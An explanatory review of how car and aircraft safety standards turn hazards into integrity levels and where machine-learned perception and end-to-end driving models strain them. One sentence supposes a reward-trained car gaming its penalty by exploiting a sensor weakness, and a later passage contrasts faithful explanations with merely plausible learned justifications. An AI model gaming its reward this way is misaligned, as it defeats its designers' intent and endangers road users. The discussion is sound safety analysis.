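# Adapting safety standards and their risk analysis to machine-learning perception

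## How safety standards turn a hazard into a requirement

A safety standard is a published set of rules for developing a machine whose failure could injure people, and for showing afterwards that it is safe enough to use. Cars, aircraft, trains, industrial plants and medical devices have separate standards, but all of them start with a risk analysis. Developers list the ways the machine could cause harm, judge how severe and how likely each would be, and use this to decide how strict the engineering has to be. This approach developed around electronics and hand-written programs. Many machines now also contain perception components, which turn the output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of nearby pedestrians and vehicles. Engineers build most of these components by machine learning, which fits a program to a large collection of examples, and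 the resulting program always makes some errors. Safety engineers and standards committees have been working since the 2010s on how to apply the older rules to such components.

Several of these standards derive from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in industry. ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts it to road vehicles. Civil aviation uses ARP4754B for developing aircraft and their systems, ARP4761A for the accompanying safety assessment, and DO-178C for software. European railways use EN 50126 for the overall safety process, EN 50129 for signalling electronics, and EN 50128 and its successor EN 50716 for software. IEC 62304 covers medical-device software and assigns it to class A, B or C depending on whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death.

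Most of these documents are not law. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that ISO 26262 binds manufacturers only indirectly, because a company facing a liability claim in the United States has a much stronger case if it can show that its work met industry best practice. In aviation, the regulation is binding, and the guidance describes one accepted way to comply with it.

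### Rating a hazard: the case of automatic emergency braking

In engineering, a hazard is usually any potential source of harm. ISO 26262 limits the term to those caused by malfunctioning behaviour, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki note in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), and it counts only injury to people as harm, not damage to the car. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that arises without a malfunction. Hazards are rated in a step called the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, is a good example because it can go wrong in two opposite ways.

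The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts from a definition of the item. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes an item as one or more systems that provide a function at the level of the whole vehicle. According to Schildbach, an item must contain at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, and its definition covers its function, limits and interfaces but not the choice of hardware and software. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a published example, SMIRK, which is an open-source demonstrator of emergency braking for pedestrians on rural roads and runs only in a simulator. It has a radar, a forward-facing camera, the algorithms that process their data, and the brakes. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that analysts ignore an item's internal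 safety mechanisms when they rate it, so a planned backup cannot lower the rating.

Next, the analysts look for malfunctions by brainstorming or using more structured methods. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in a workshop: a "missed pedestrian", where the system fails to brake for somebody on the road, and "ghost braking", where it brakes hard for no good reason.

A malfunction on an empty road may hurt nobody, so analysts combine each malfunction with driving situations, and each combination is a hazardous event. A few variables can produce many situations. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, written for the US road-safety regulator, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) built 201 situations from six variables: speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians.

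Each hazardous event then gets three ratings. Becker and colleagues reproduce the classes from the standard:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
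| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Severity can follow the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 to 6. An event belongs in S3 if it carries more than a 10 percent chance of an injury of grade 5 or 6. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, not how often the malfunction occurs. Becker and colleagues gave E4 to a situation that could plausibly take up more than a tenth of driving time. The German car industry's association publishes a catalogue of suggested exposure classes for common situations. Controllability is the chance that the driver or other people near the vehicle react in time to avert the harm. An annex to the standard gives rough figures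 of at least 99 percent of people averting the harm at C1 and fewer than 90 percent at C3.

The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The standard gives the levels in a table, and Schildbach reproduces every cell with a rule based on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any of the three, gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary good engineering is enough. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, 18 give QM and only one gives ASIL D.

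*A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (Sini and Violante, 2020) used simulation to rate the hazard of missing braking. It ran twelve standard test situations with another car ahead, in which a model of an emergency-braking system was switched off without warning the simulated driver, who never braked. Severity was based on the speed difference at impact (36 km/h or more was S3), and controllability on the time left before the collision (4 seconds or more was C1, under 3 seconds was C3). In one test, the car approached a stationary vehicle at 80 km/h and hit it at 74 km/h, which is S3. The driver would have had 5.7 seconds before the collision, which is C1. With exposure at E4, the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B. Seven of the twelve tests received this rating.

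Sini and Violante left unwanted braking out of their analysis, but it can be rated from other researchers' work. Geronimi, Abadie and Becker (2016), in *Methodology to Assess and to Validate the Dependability*, identify the main risk as a following vehicle that reacts too slowly and collides with the braking car. Borg and colleagues judged that ghost braking can be fatal (severity S3) and that the driver has no chance to counteract it (controllability C3). If cars have another vehicle close behind them for more than a tenth of their driving time, exposure is E4 and the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. Becker and colleagues assigned the same level to unintended deceleration caused by a fault in the brake system.

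| Malfunction and situation | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking; approach to a stationary car at 80 km/h | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| No braking; car 12 m ahead slows gently (2 m/s²) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |
| No braking; car 12 m ahead brakes hard (6 m/s²) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Unwanted hard braking; another car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

Braking for nothing needs stricter engineering than failing to brake for a person because the driver can compensate only for the second failure. When the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, and the car is no worse off than one without the system, whereas nobody can undo an emergency stop in front of a lorry. The ordering therefore holds only while a driver is paying attention. Schildbach points out that the controllability rating generally rises to C3 in a vehicle that drives itself. The missed obstacle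 in the first row then also adds up to 10, and both failures need ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), however, lists some types of unwanted braking under ASIL D and others under C.

The third row shows how much room the method leaves for judgement. As Becker and colleagues note, ISO 26262 requires a hazard to take the most severe level found for it, so one ASIL D among twelve tests should make the whole hazard ASIL D. Sini and Violante nevertheless assigned ASIL B to the safety goal, the requirement meant to prevent the hazard, because, they argued, a driver who follows at 12 metres is misusing the system. They had also given every test situation the highest exposure class, without statistics. A sudden hard stop by a car that close ahead is surely rarer than that class implies, and at E2 the sum would have been 8, which gives ASIL B without any appeal to misuse.

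Experts also disagree with each other. In the study by Becker and colleagues, one analyst rated unintended acceleration in a motorway situation C2, another rated it C3, and they never resolved the difference. Sini and Violante cite earlier research in which different groups of engineers rated the same safety goal differently and sometimes changed their own ratings. Because the ASIL is determined by the sum of the three ratings, a disagreement of one class in any of them changes the result by one ASIL.

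### From the safety goal to the software

For every hazardous event that receives an ASIL, the developers must write a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement for the whole vehicle. Sini and Violante's goal is that the system brakes when there are obstacles in front of the vehicle. The goal for ghost braking would be to prevent unintended deceleration, and some manufacturers add a threshold to such a goal, such as 0.2 g. The ASIL applies to the goal rather than the function, so one function can have goals with different ASILs.

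The developers then break each goal down into functional safety requirements, which state what the system must do to meet it. Technical safety requirements apply these to a particular design, and hardware and software requirements follow from them. The conventional brake system that Becker and colleagues analysed needed eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal or requirement it is derived from, or the strictest ASIL if it is derived from several. A pedestrian detector whose output decides both when to brake and when not to brake would inherit ASIL D from the ghost-braking goal, even though missed pedestrians alone would require only ASIL B. The standard allows developers to give two elements lower levels than the requirement itself if each element can satisfy the requirement and the two are sufficiently independent.

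The level that software inherits determines how the team has to work. ISO 26262 lists methods in tables and marks each one as recommended, highly recommended or neither for each level. Salay and colleagues reproduce the table for handling errors in a software architecture. Graceful degradation, where a system sheds functions in an orderly way when something fails, is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy has no recommendation at A and B, but is recommended at C and highly recommended at D. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 such methods, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage. The arrangement remains in force, and *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the level of rigour under the 2018 edition in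 the same terms.

Engineers apply the methods within a sequence of work that they draw as a letter V. They refine requirements down the left side, from the vehicle to the architecture to the individual software unit, and verify each refinement against the one above it. The code sits at the bottom. They test up the right side, first the units, then the assembled software, then the complete system, each against the requirements at the same height on the left. The evidence from these steps goes into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. An assessor can use it to trace a line of code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

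### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

Hardware in the same car must instead meet a limit on its rate of random failures, which occur when components wear out or break. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but the failure rate across many chips is steady enough to measure, so engineers can add up the rates of all the parts and compare the total with the limit. ISO 26262 expresses the limit in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Schildbach gives the targets for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal as 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL C and B. If the control unit of an ASIL D braking function accounts for 3 FIT, 7 remain for the rest of the hardware. He adds that these are development targets and that finished systems usually have much lower failure rates.

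Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Such failures are called systematic, and hardware can have them too if its design is wrong. Installing a spare protects against random failures, but two copies of a faulty program fail together. Even writing the program twice may not help much, since Schildbach cites experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program and made many of the same errors. A complex system also has too many possible states to test exhaustively. The standards therefore regulate how software is developed instead of setting a failure rate for it. Salay and Czarnecki condense this into the principle that if a team develops software with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure is acceptable. For ASIL D software, an assessor checks that the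 team applied the methods for that level.

ISO 26262 makes an exception for components with a long record in the field. Their developers may argue that they are "proven in use" if they meet a numerical limit on incidents, which Schildbach gives as one in a billion hours for ASIL D. This exception does not cover a newly trained detector, which has no such record.

The other families divide the work in the same way. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous or frequent use, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, reaching between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. For functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the bands give the probability of failure per demand, from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. Developers show by calculation that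 random hardware failures stay within the band. For software, the SIL determines which development methods are used.

Aviation starts from the severity of a "failure condition", roughly what other industries call a hazard. The FAA, the US regulator, sets the limits below in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last column gives the usual development assurance level (DAL), which grades the rigour of the development process from E to A.

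| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

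The limit applies to the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the hours they fly. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is intended to ensure that the condition never occurs. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 50,000 hours each accumulates 5 × 10⁷ hours, so a catastrophic condition exactly at the limit would have about a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and it uses the calculated values to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

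The severity of a failure determines both the limit on its probability and the DAL. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls the limit a quantitative safety objective and describes how developers divide it among the parts of a system. In conventional aircraft, they have divided it only down to the hardware. Software gets a DAL but no numerical share, because software guidelines deliberately avoid the idea of a failure probability. The FAA's reasoning resembles Schildbach's. Direct inspection and exhaustive tests may be enough for a simple system, but such tests are impossible or impractical for a complex one, so disciplined development has to replace them. The more severe the failure, the more disciplined the development must be. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, add that the architecture can influence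 the DAL, for example where a redundant design reduces the effect of a failure.

### What a perception component does

A learned detector is software whose decision rules are learned from examples rather than written by people. In supervised learning, which Delseny and colleagues consider the most realistic first step towards certification, developers collect inputs with their correct answers, such as camera images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. They choose a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and an algorithm changes the parameters until the function's answers on these training examples are close to the correct ones. The resulting function is the model. It is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also gives correct answers for images outside the training set. Pai uses "ML component" to mean the model together with the software and hardware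 needed to run it, including the processing before and after.

SMIRK's detector belongs to YOLO, a widely used family of neural networks that process each image in a single pass. It returns boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. A misperception, an output that differs from the truth, takes two basic forms here. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier study of SMIRK, sets out the possible outcomes. A pedestrian is present and the model reports one (a true positive) or reports nothing (a false negative, or missed detection). Or there is no pedestrian, and the model reports nothing (a true negative) or reports one anyway (a false positive, or false detection). Two common measures follow from counting these:

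Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, so a recall of 93 percent means it misses 7 percent. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. Someone has to choose the confidence score above which the system treats a box as a pedestrian, and a higher threshold removes false detections but adds missed ones. In an emergency-braking system, false detections can cause ghost braking, where the car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there. A driver can often compensate for a missed detection, but nobody can compensate for ghost braking. Borg and colleagues faced the same trade-off when choosing among candidate models. It was built into the formula that ranked the models, and they advise project teams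 to agree on it beforehand.

All such figures hold only under particular conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system should work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. SMIRK's first version had a very narrow ODD, with a straight road, perfect conditions and a single pedestrian. Some inputs within an ODD are common and others rare, and the operational profile is the probability distribution over them.

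The profile also makes it possible to speak of a failure probability for something that fails systematically. A model that no longer learns after its release is deterministic, as Pai explains: the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. Chance enters through the images. If Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and e(x) equals 1 when the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

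probability of failure = Σ e(x) · Pr(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

Suppose a detector fails on every image in which the sun is low and directly ahead, and on no others. If such images make up 0.5 percent of those it receives, its failure probability is 0.5 percent, even though no single failure is random. The same model has a different failure probability under a different profile, such as a road that runs due west and carries evening commuters.

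Engineers accept a component that errs in this way because they have no alternative for many perception tasks. These tasks involve categories that people created for their own purposes, such as "pedestrian". Salay and colleagues, following earlier researchers, argue that rules capture such categories only partly. A programmer can specify that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall and use that rule to discard some false detections. But no list of such rules covers a child in a costume, a man carrying a mattress and a woman half hidden by a van while excluding statues and posters. Detectors learn the category from examples, as people partly do.

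For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues started with a single system requirement: the car shall brake automatically if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement for the learned component to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision. The "only if" became a requirement to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. More detailed requirements set numerical limits. The detector may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres and may report false ones in at most 0.1 percent of images within 80 metres. In 99 percent of five-image sequences, it may not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. These limits are error rates, a kind of target that the standards reserve for hardware. Borg and colleagues adapted them from a published pedestrian detector for road crossings rather than calculating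 them from the severity, exposure and controllability of the two hazards. They took an accompanying accuracy target of 93 percent from a worked example in AMLAS, a guide to safety cases for machine learning from the University of York.

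## Where machine learning breaks the standards' assumptions

SMIRK's detector may miss up to 7 percent of nearby pedestrians and still meet its requirements. The software rules of ISO 26262 have no place for such a figure, because the committee wrote them for programs that people design step by step. The rules rest on five assumptions:

- Developers can specify in full what a component must do.
- They can check each stage of the design against the stage above it.
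- Assessors can read the code and trace it to a requirement.
- The software consists of distinct parts that keep their structure.
- A team that works with enough rigour leaves a negligible number of errors.

A learned component breaks each of these at least partly.

### Specification and refinement

A full specification lets an assessor reason about untested cases. For example, the rule "report any object closer than 10 metres" covers every possible radar reading. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a training set gives the right answer for a finite number of examples but does not specify it for any other input. Developers cannot be sure that the examples represent what the car will encounter. Dangerous situations also tend to be scarce in the training set because they are rare on the road.

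Rules can describe pedestrians only partly, and even a partial rule is hard to apply. Suppose the rule is that any standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. The software receives a grid of pixels, so it must first find the legs and arms, and "leg" is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The aviation engineers Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, also cite pedestrian detection as a typical task that is difficult to specify.

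Salay and colleagues note that developers can still completely state the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", and trace it to a hazard. Developers can also specify what the training data must contain and check the collected data against those requirements. But the specification lacks a level between these two that states which images count as containing a pedestrian.

The gap also interrupts the sequence of checks down the left side of the V. Checking each refinement against the one above catches mistakes before the next stage builds on them, and it gives the safety case an unbroken chain from hazard to code. With machine learning, developers go from "identify pedestrians" to millions of numerical parameters in one automated step. Training compares the model's answers with the labels, but this only brings the model into line with the training set, as far as the model and the algorithm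 allow. If the people who labelled the images overlooked wheelchair users, a model that ignores wheelchair users agrees with its data. This counts as an error only if there is a requirement that exists independently of the data.

### Inspection, tracing and stable parts

Assessors of conventional software read the code and check which requirement each piece serves. They also check structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Unexecuted code indicates either a missing test or a function that nobody asked for.

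A neural network's code is mostly a short routine for multiplying and adding, and its behaviour depends on the parameters. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the difficulty of mapping lines of code to requirements as a gap in aircraft certification. Structural coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100 percent coverage. Researchers have proposed other coverage measures for neural networks, but a high score on one does not link any parameter to a requirement.

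Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 depends on having a specification and on being able to interpret the software. For each ASIL, they added up the methods that would remain usable, counting a highly recommended method twice as much as a recommended one, and divided by the total for all methods. Averaged over the four levels, the results are:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
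|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

An opaque model makes verification much harder, because methods such as inspections and walk-throughs require someone to understand what they are reading. It has little effect on testing, which only compares outputs with expected answers. A pedestrian detector built on a neural network has both problems, so the most it can achieve is the lower figure in each column, about a quarter for verification and half for testing.

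ISO 26262 also requires developers to divide software into components of limited size, each with a coherent job. An assessor can then understand a complex system piece by piece, and keep most of an earlier assessment when only one piece changes. A learned detector can be one such piece, but it has no stable pieces inside it. Salay and colleagues explain that training can produce a different model even from the same data, because the algorithm settles on one of many possible solutions. Two solutions may behave alike and still differ greatly in structure. If a team adds images of wheelchair users and retrains the model, the team cannot assume that the model still handles cyclists as before.

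### Rigour and the errors that remain

A disciplined team can avoid or remove mistakes in a program, but a learned model will have some error even if the team makes no mistakes. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of this error. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model may contain no function that matches the true one. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of all possible inputs. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm may stop before it finds the best parameters for that sample. More data, larger models and better algorithms can reduce these errors.

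ISO 26262 requires the tests of a software unit to demonstrate that the unit provides its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failed test is therefore serious, at every ASIL, and needs careful assessment. Programmers can meet this requirement because they can correct the program for any input they know it fails on. A finished model usually still fails on some of its test images, and the software rules, unlike the hardware limits, make no allowance for these failures.

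Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could make the error rate acceptable at a high ASIL, because the number of combinations of conditions grows too fast for any data set to cover. They conclude that the standard must require the surrounding system to tolerate the errors, for example by comparing two differently trained detectors.

### Adapting ISO 26262

In a 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues reviewed the ten parts of the first edition of ISO 26262 for places where a learned component would need different treatment from other software. They found five areas, all in the parts on hazard analysis and software development.

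| Area | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | People can come to harm through their reliance on automation, without a malfunction | Broaden the definition of a hazard |
| Faults and failure modes | Faults can lie in the training data, learning algorithm or network structure | Require fault-finding tools designed for machine learning |
| Training sets | Examples take the place of a full specification | Require partial specifications, data-set requirements and fault tolerance |
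| Level of use | A single model can replace the whole software architecture | Allow machine learning only for individual components |
| Software techniques | Many required techniques apply only to code | State the purpose of a technique instead of its details |

The case for a broader definition of a hazard concerns how automation affects drivers. A driver who overestimates an assistance system may stop watching the road, and one who rarely steers may lose the skill to take over. ISO 26262 already requires developers to consider foreseeable misuse, but a loss of skill involves neither misuse nor a malfunction. Other unusual hazards fit the existing definition. For example, a car trained by rewards and penalties might avoid the penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting a weakness in its distance sensor. This would be an ordinary malfunction because it is caused by a fault in the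 reward.

The standard's first edition lists 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture. Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 by whether developers could use them on a learned component directly, after adaptation, or not at all. Boundary value analysis works directly because it treats the component as a closed box. So does fault injection, which in a neural network means breaking connections or changing parameters at random. A walk-through needs adaptation, since nobody can follow a network line by line. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a model. About 40 percent of the 34 techniques could not be used at all. Many of the highly recommended techniques could be used directly, but mostly those for the lower ASILs, so the standard was least useful for the most dangerous hazards.

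They proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clearer to reviewers, so the standard could ask for any accepted technique that increases clarity. This would remove the bias towards conventional code. But it helps only where machine learning has a mature technique with the same purpose, and Salay and Czarnecki wrote in 2018 that the field had not yet reached consensus on most good practice.

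Their 2018 report turned the recommendations into draft requirements. It also analysed the 2011 edition, not the revision that ISO published in 2018. It counts 83 methods instead of the earlier 75 because it includes eight topics for coding guidelines, not because the standard grew. The revision did not remove the underlying difficulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the 2018 edition as fault-oriented and notes that it requires individual software components to have safety requirements, verification and test evidence.

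The first new requirement is a decision gate. Before using machine learning, developers must show that a programmed component could not do the job acceptably. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", which nobody can specify completely, with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which a programmer could implement with radar or laser sensors. The second can replace the first because a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. The substitution fails if the car cannot avoid a collision and has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. It may also work poorly for emergency braking, because a system that brakes hard for any object, including a drifting plastic bag, causes more of the ghost braking that requires ASIL D.

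Where the gate lets machine learning through, developers must write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the data. A partial specification is a rule that every correct answer obeys, although the rule does not determine the answer. One kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output alone. If F is the detector and g is an operation that adds falling snow to an image, then

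F(g(x)) = F(x) for every image x.

Developers can use such a rule to generate extra training images, guide training, check the finished model, or watch for errors on the road. The data requirements must ensure that the examples cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous.

Partial specifications are not enough on their own for a safety argument. A detector that never reports a pedestrian gives the same answer with and without snow, so it satisfies an invariant that requires this. It also satisfies any upper limit on a pedestrian's height. These rules exclude some absurd answers, but developers still have to measure how often the remaining answers are wrong.

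### Failures that are frequent and clustered

On failure analysis, Salay and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262 needed no change. Engineers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences up through the system. The 2017 paper argues that a fault in a learned component, whatever its origin, can only cause more incorrect outputs. Most failures of ordinary software are also incorrect outputs, so the analysis should be the same.

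A missed pedestrian has the same effect on the brakes whether the cause is a programming error or an unrepresentative training set, so analysts can assess the effects of the failure without knowing anything about neural networks.

The standards' risk analysis treats failures as exceptional. This is reasonable for a conventional program, because developers remove the cause of an incorrect output when they find it. But a detector allowed to miss 7 percent of pedestrians will keep missing them throughout its life. Listing failure modes is therefore not enough. Engineers must also determine how the car behaves when the detector is regularly wrong, and how often it can be wrong before the risk becomes unacceptable.

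Errors also come in clusters, which can't be seen from an average error rate. Suppose a detector misses 7 percent of pedestrians and the system examines five successive images. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in all five would be 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. If the detector instead always misses certain people, such as those in dark clothing at dusk, and never misses anyone else, it misses 7 percent of people in all five images, or about one person in 14. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues limited such runs of misses with a separate requirement on five-image sequences.

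Failures cluster under particular conditions in both conventional software and learned components. A programmer who finds the faulty line in conventional software can usually work out which inputs trigger it, but nobody can read the corresponding conditions from a network's parameters. A network's failures are also likely to cluster where errors do the most harm, because training sets contain few rare and dangerous situations. A failure analysis of a learned component therefore has to include how often it fails and under what conditions, along with the kinds of wrong output.

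### The parallel analysis in aviation

The aviation industry reached a similar conclusion. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence. Gabreau and colleagues describe it as having more than 500 engineers, with members from the American and European regulators. The committee's first major document was published in April 2021, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examines whether the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with a typical machine-learning project. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* describes the task as finding out how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

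The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists three ways machine learning differs from conventional software engineering. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge that people have written down as requirements. People cannot directly understand the design of a complex model, whereas conventional software is designed to be understood and audited. The details that training produces are also not traceable to functional requirements, as source code is.

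Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the 2021 document. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour that conventional checks are unlikely to reveal. Engineers must also connect a component whose performance they describe in probabilities to conventional systems that they expect to behave predictably. Training usually takes place on powerful computers on the ground, but the aircraft's smaller computer may run a converted version of the model, which can differ slightly from the original unless engineers control the conversion. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that both the European and the American regulator have endorsed the committee's concerns. The 2021 document concludes that the traditional methods of development assurance are not sufficient on their own.

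### Why the hazard analysis survives

Supporters of the existing standards can answer much of this criticism. When engineers analyse a whole vehicle or aircraft, they examine what happens if a function fails, and that does not depend on how the function is implemented. A car that brakes for no reason in front of a lorry is equally dangerous whether its software uses rules or a neural network.

Current practice supports the reply. The committee's 2025 presentation still requires a functional hazard assessment for every aircraft system with a learned component and does not change the system-level standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the safety assessment largely remains unchanged, although machine learning requires some additional considerations. For cars, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 together with ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial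 intelligence, to a model that estimates how much charge a battery holds. The safety requirements still start from the item and pass down through the system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the learned part, so even a conventional program that prepares the model's inputs stays under ISO 26262.

The reply has two limits. First, the controllability rating assumes a driver who can react, but a convincing assistance system may make drivers less attentive, as Salay and colleagues warned, in which case the function's design affects one of the three ratings. Second, when the requirements reach the learned component, the ASIL specifies methods for a programming team but gives a machine-learning team no limit on how many pedestrians the detector may miss, for how many images in a row, or at what distance. The existing hazard analysis can establish that missed pedestrians are dangerous, but somebody must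 add a step that turns this into a limit on errors.

### End-to-end driving models

Engineers traditionally divide driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. In an end-to-end system, one network learns to turn sensor data directly into steering commands or a path for the car to follow. Researchers demonstrated such steering in 2016. In a 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues' firmest recommendation was that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end systems, because the standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components and such a network has none. They added that end-to-end learning can in some cases need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture.

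Carmakers did not follow the advice. *物理AI重塑智驾* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) reports that in March 2024 Tesla released a version of its driving software in which a single network replaced 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Chinese manufacturers introduced systems with two linked networks on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, and single-network systems in 2025 and 2026. Some of the latest systems are vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with language before producing a driving action.

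Data is less of a concern than it was. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small camera-only model that trains in under a day on one machine with eight GPUs. In simulation, it outperformed two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's end-to-end model. This shows that competent end-to-end driving no longer requires enormous resources, but not that the error rate is low enough for a high ASIL.

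In a conventional design, the requirement not to miss pedestrians applies to the detector, and engineers can check it by comparing the detector's list of pedestrians with the pedestrians actually present. A purely end-to-end model produces no such list, so every requirement about pedestrians applies to the entire model, and engineers can judge it only by how the car drives. 中国汽车报's *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026) reports from the Chinese industry that the causes of such a model's mistakes are also hard to find.

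The same article lists the ability to explain decisions in words as an advantage of vision-language-action models. That ability could help engineers with debugging, but it is weak evidence for a safety case. Salay and Czarnecki distinguished explanations that describe a model's actual reasoning from justifications that the model has learned to give because people find them plausible, and accepted only such explanations as a basis for assurance. A sentence such as "slowing for a cyclist" counts as evidence only if someone has shown that the cyclist caused the car to slow down.

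Manufacturers now use models trained by other companies, which creates another difficulty. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA published the parameters of Alpamayo 1 but neither its 80,000 hours of training data nor its training procedure. A manufacturer with only that release could not check the data against any requirements, even though data requirements are the main substitute for the missing specification. This problem is becoming commercially important. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 vehicles in Europe. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the similar division of responsibility between carmakers and the suppliers of large language models. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models,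 including for answers that arrive too late.

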